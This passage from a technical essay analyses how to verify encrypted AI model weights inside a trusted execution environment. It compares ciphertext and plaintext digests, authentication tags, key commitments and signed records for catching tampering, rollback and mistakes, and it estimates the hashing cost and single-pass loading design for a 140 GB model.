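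| Provider encrypts the wrong model by mistake | Missed | Missed | Caught after decryption | Caught after decryption |

Under the plaintext policy, the authentication tag detects a changed bit before the loader finishes computing the plaintext digest. Without tags, the digest would still detect the change at the end.

Either digest catches a rollback to an older version, such as version 6, but only if the policy no longer lists that version's digest. If version 6 was encrypted separately for 50 customers, the provider has to remove either 50 ciphertext digests or one plaintext digest. If it relies on ciphertext digests and misses one, that customer's operator can still go back to version 6.

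A ciphertext digest doesn't expose a dishonest distributor who alters the model and then computes the digest, because the digest will match the altered file. If the provider encrypted the weights and the distributor only delivered them, the provider's ciphertext digest would reveal a replacement.

The ciphertext digest can't detect the use of a second key because the file stays the same, but checking the key commitment in the copy record would detect it before decryption. The commitment protects an auditor or client only if they hold the expected values themselves, since a dishonest provider who controls the policy could change those values along with the key.

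Suppose an employee selects an untested version of the model by mistake, and a script encrypts it and publishes a digest of the ciphertext. The tags and the ciphertext digest will both verify, even though the model is the wrong one. A plaintext digest reveals the mistake only if somebody recorded it when the right model was tested. If the same script computes the plaintext digest just before encrypting the weights, it records the wrong model's digest and the check passes.

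The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. The provider can also decrypt each new copy once on its own machines and compare the result with the model record, to catch any mistake before sending 140 GB to a customer.

The plaintext digest catches all five problems on its own. For these problems, adding the ciphertext digest only lets some checks happen earlier. It also lets people without a key check the file, and lets a key broker refuse to release the key for an unapproved file. Only the ciphertext digest can catch an outdated encrypted copy of the right model. For example, after a data key leaks, a provider may want to find every site that still uses the copy encrypted under that key.

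### How many values change?

Suppose the provider of the 140 GB model starts with one encrypted copy, which it sends to all 50 customers. It then does three things:

1. It replaces the data key as a routine precaution and encrypts the same weights again.
2. It gives each customer a separately encrypted copy with its own data key.
3. It releases a new version of the model to all 50 customers.

| Event | Tag only | Ciphertext digest | Plaintext digest | Both |
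|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data key for the shared copy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate copies for 50 customers | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| New version for 50 customers | 0 | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| Total new values | 0 | 101 | 1 | 102 |

A provider that already tracks ciphertext digests can name both kinds by adding one value, the plaintext digest. Adding ciphertext digests when a provider tracks only the plaintext digest raises the total from 1 value to 102. Key commitments would add another 101, because each new data key needs its own.

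The gap grows with the number of key changes. If the provider replaces all 50 data keys every month and releases four new versions a year, it needs 600 ciphertext digests but only four plaintext digests each year. The zeros for the tag-only policy understate the work involved, because that provider has to retire old keys reliably to prevent rollbacks.

Signed records reduce the number of changes to the policy. The policy can name the approved signers, the minimum model version and each customer's minimum copy number instead of listing every digest. A new customer's copy needs a new record and a minimum copy number, but no digest in the policy. For a new version, the provider changes the minimum version once. To block an old copy of the same version, the provider raises that customer's minimum copy number.

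The provider must still create and deliver the 102 values, but it can automate this during encryption. However, an attacker who steals an approved signing key can create records that the policy accepts. An attacker with a distributor's key could sign copy records, but the loader would still compare the weights with the provider's model record.

### What does hashing 140 GB cost?

Hashing can take longer than decryption. In *crypto*, a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Biggers (2024) compared four fast implementations of AES-256-GCM on 16 KB messages. They encrypted 11,120 to 13,139 MB per second, or 140 GB in 11 to 13 seconds. Decryption should take about as long, because GCM does nearly the same work to decrypt as to encrypt.

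Encryption and decryption speeds depend heavily on the software. When Biggers added the new code to Linux, encryption of 16 KB messages became 103% faster on AMD's Zen 4 processors and 157% faster on Intel's Sapphire Rapids. *amd64 alder*, a page of benchmarks from an Intel Golden Cove core, lists a slower implementation that takes 1.42 processor cycles per byte to decrypt long messages with AES-256-GCM. At 3 billion cycles per second, it would take about 66 seconds to decrypt 140 GB.

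The speed of SHA-256 depends mainly on whether the processor has special instructions for it. In CryptoHives' *Windows X64 AMD Ryzen 5 7600X Hash Benchmarks*, these instructions made it about 4.5 times faster than software alone. BLAKE3, a newer hash function, is usually faster still on a processor that can work on many values at once. The table assumes rounded speeds of 2 GB per second for SHA-256 with the special instructions and 7 GB per second for BLAKE3, and uses Biggers' fastest result for AES-GCM. All times are for one processor core.

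| Operation on 140 GB | Speed | Once | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-256-GCM decryption | 13.1 GB/s | 11 seconds | Not needed |
| BLAKE3 | 7 GB/s | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |
| SHA-256, special instructions | 2 GB/s | 70 seconds | 140 seconds |
| SHA-256, software only | 0.44 GB/s | 315 seconds | 630 seconds |

Real systems can be slower. Hashing 140 GB at the speed of Duddu and He's system would take 8 to 10 minutes, assuming their model used 2 bytes per parameter.

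An ordinary SHA-256 digest can't be split between cores, because each step needs the result of the one before. But two cores can compute the two digests at the same time, so both are ready after about 70 seconds. The second digest uses more processor time but hardly delays the model.

To go faster, the loader can hash each 1 MiB segment separately and then hash the list of results. Decryption and both sets of hashes take about 151 seconds of processor time, or 9.4 seconds if 16 cores share the work equally. A drive that reads 7 GB per second takes 20 seconds to supply the file, so the drive would be the bottleneck. BLAKE3 is built as a tree of hashes, which lets it use many cores without a separate list.

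If a faster method is used, the record has to specify the method and the segment size, and anyone comparing the model with a published SHA-256 digest needs an ordinary SHA-256 digest of it. The calculation also leaves out delays elsewhere in the system, which may be why Modelwrap's block-by-block checks made loading about 80% slower in Tinfoil's tests.

### Both digests in one pass

The loader does not have to read the file twice. SHA-256 keeps only a small internal state as it works through its input, so the loader can update both hashes as the segments arrive:

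1. Copy the next encrypted segment into protected memory, with its nonce and tag.
2. Add these bytes to the running hash of the encrypted file.
3. Check the tag and decrypt the segment.
4. Add the decrypted bytes to the running hash of the weights.
5. After the last segment, finish both hashes and compare them with the signed records.

The loader also adds the file's header to the first hash, since H(C) covers the complete file.

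This saves a second read of 140 GB, or about 20 seconds on the same drive. However, it gives up the main advantage of the ciphertext digest, because by the time the loader can compare H(C), the broker has released the key and the loader has decrypted everything.

A list of segment hashes restores part of that advantage. If the copy record names the hash of the list, the loader can check each encrypted segment before decrypting it and still read the file in one pass. If the operator supplies version 6, the loader stops at the first segment. Tschofenig and colleagues mention a similar improvement for firmware, with a hash for each sector of flash memory, but leave the details out of their draft. If a broker requires the ciphertext digest before it releases the key, the loader must still hash the file first.

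A running hash can be compared with the expected digest only after the whole file has been read, so it cannot verify part of the file before then. Nothing should use the weights before that comparison, because a distributor could have changed a single layer near the end of the file.

Even loading the decrypted file before checking its digest can be dangerous, because some models use pickle, a Python format that can run code while it loads. If a distributor hid code in such a file, it would run inside the TEE, where it might be able to read the data key or the prompts. The loader should treat the file as plain bytes until the digest matches. To save time, it can copy the bytes to GPU memory during the check, as long as the model does not run and the loader erases them if the check fails.

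### The case against naming both

Much of the checking is redundant. A provider that encrypts its own weights can fix the model with a ciphertext digest and a key commitment, as long as it encrypted the right file. If it uses a plaintext digest instead, adding a ciphertext digest mostly saves time by catching bad files sooner. Tschofenig and colleagues aim for manifests that are "secure but not redundant", and avoiding extra work makes sense on small devices. Another minute of processor time matters less on a server that loads a 140 GB model, so redundancy alone is a weak objection here.

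Outdated values are a more serious problem. A provider that issues 600 ciphertext digests a year has 600 chances to send a customer a new file without the matching record. The loader would then reject valid weights and the service would not start. After a few such failures, administrators might leave old digests on the approved list as a precaution, which would let an operator bring back an old model. Generating the record automatically during encryption and delivering it with the file makes such mismatches less likely.

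The provider also has to decide what the loader should do when only one digest matches. It should stop and report which check failed. If only the plaintext digest fails, the likely causes are a wrong key, a second model or a mistake in the records. If only the ciphertext digest fails, the weights are right but the encrypted copy is not on the list. A policy that accepted either match alone would allow the distributor's altered model, because its ciphertext digest is correct.

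Naming both digests can also reveal more to the operator. The operator may recognise a public model from its plaintext digest, and can tell from the link between the two records which encrypted copies contain the same weights. To prevent this, the provider can keep the model record and the reference to it in encrypted metadata, or give each copy its own model record with a freshly randomised commitment in place of H(M). The second method requires the provider to sign 50 model records instead of one, and an auditor needs each copy's random value to confirm that all the copies contain the same model.
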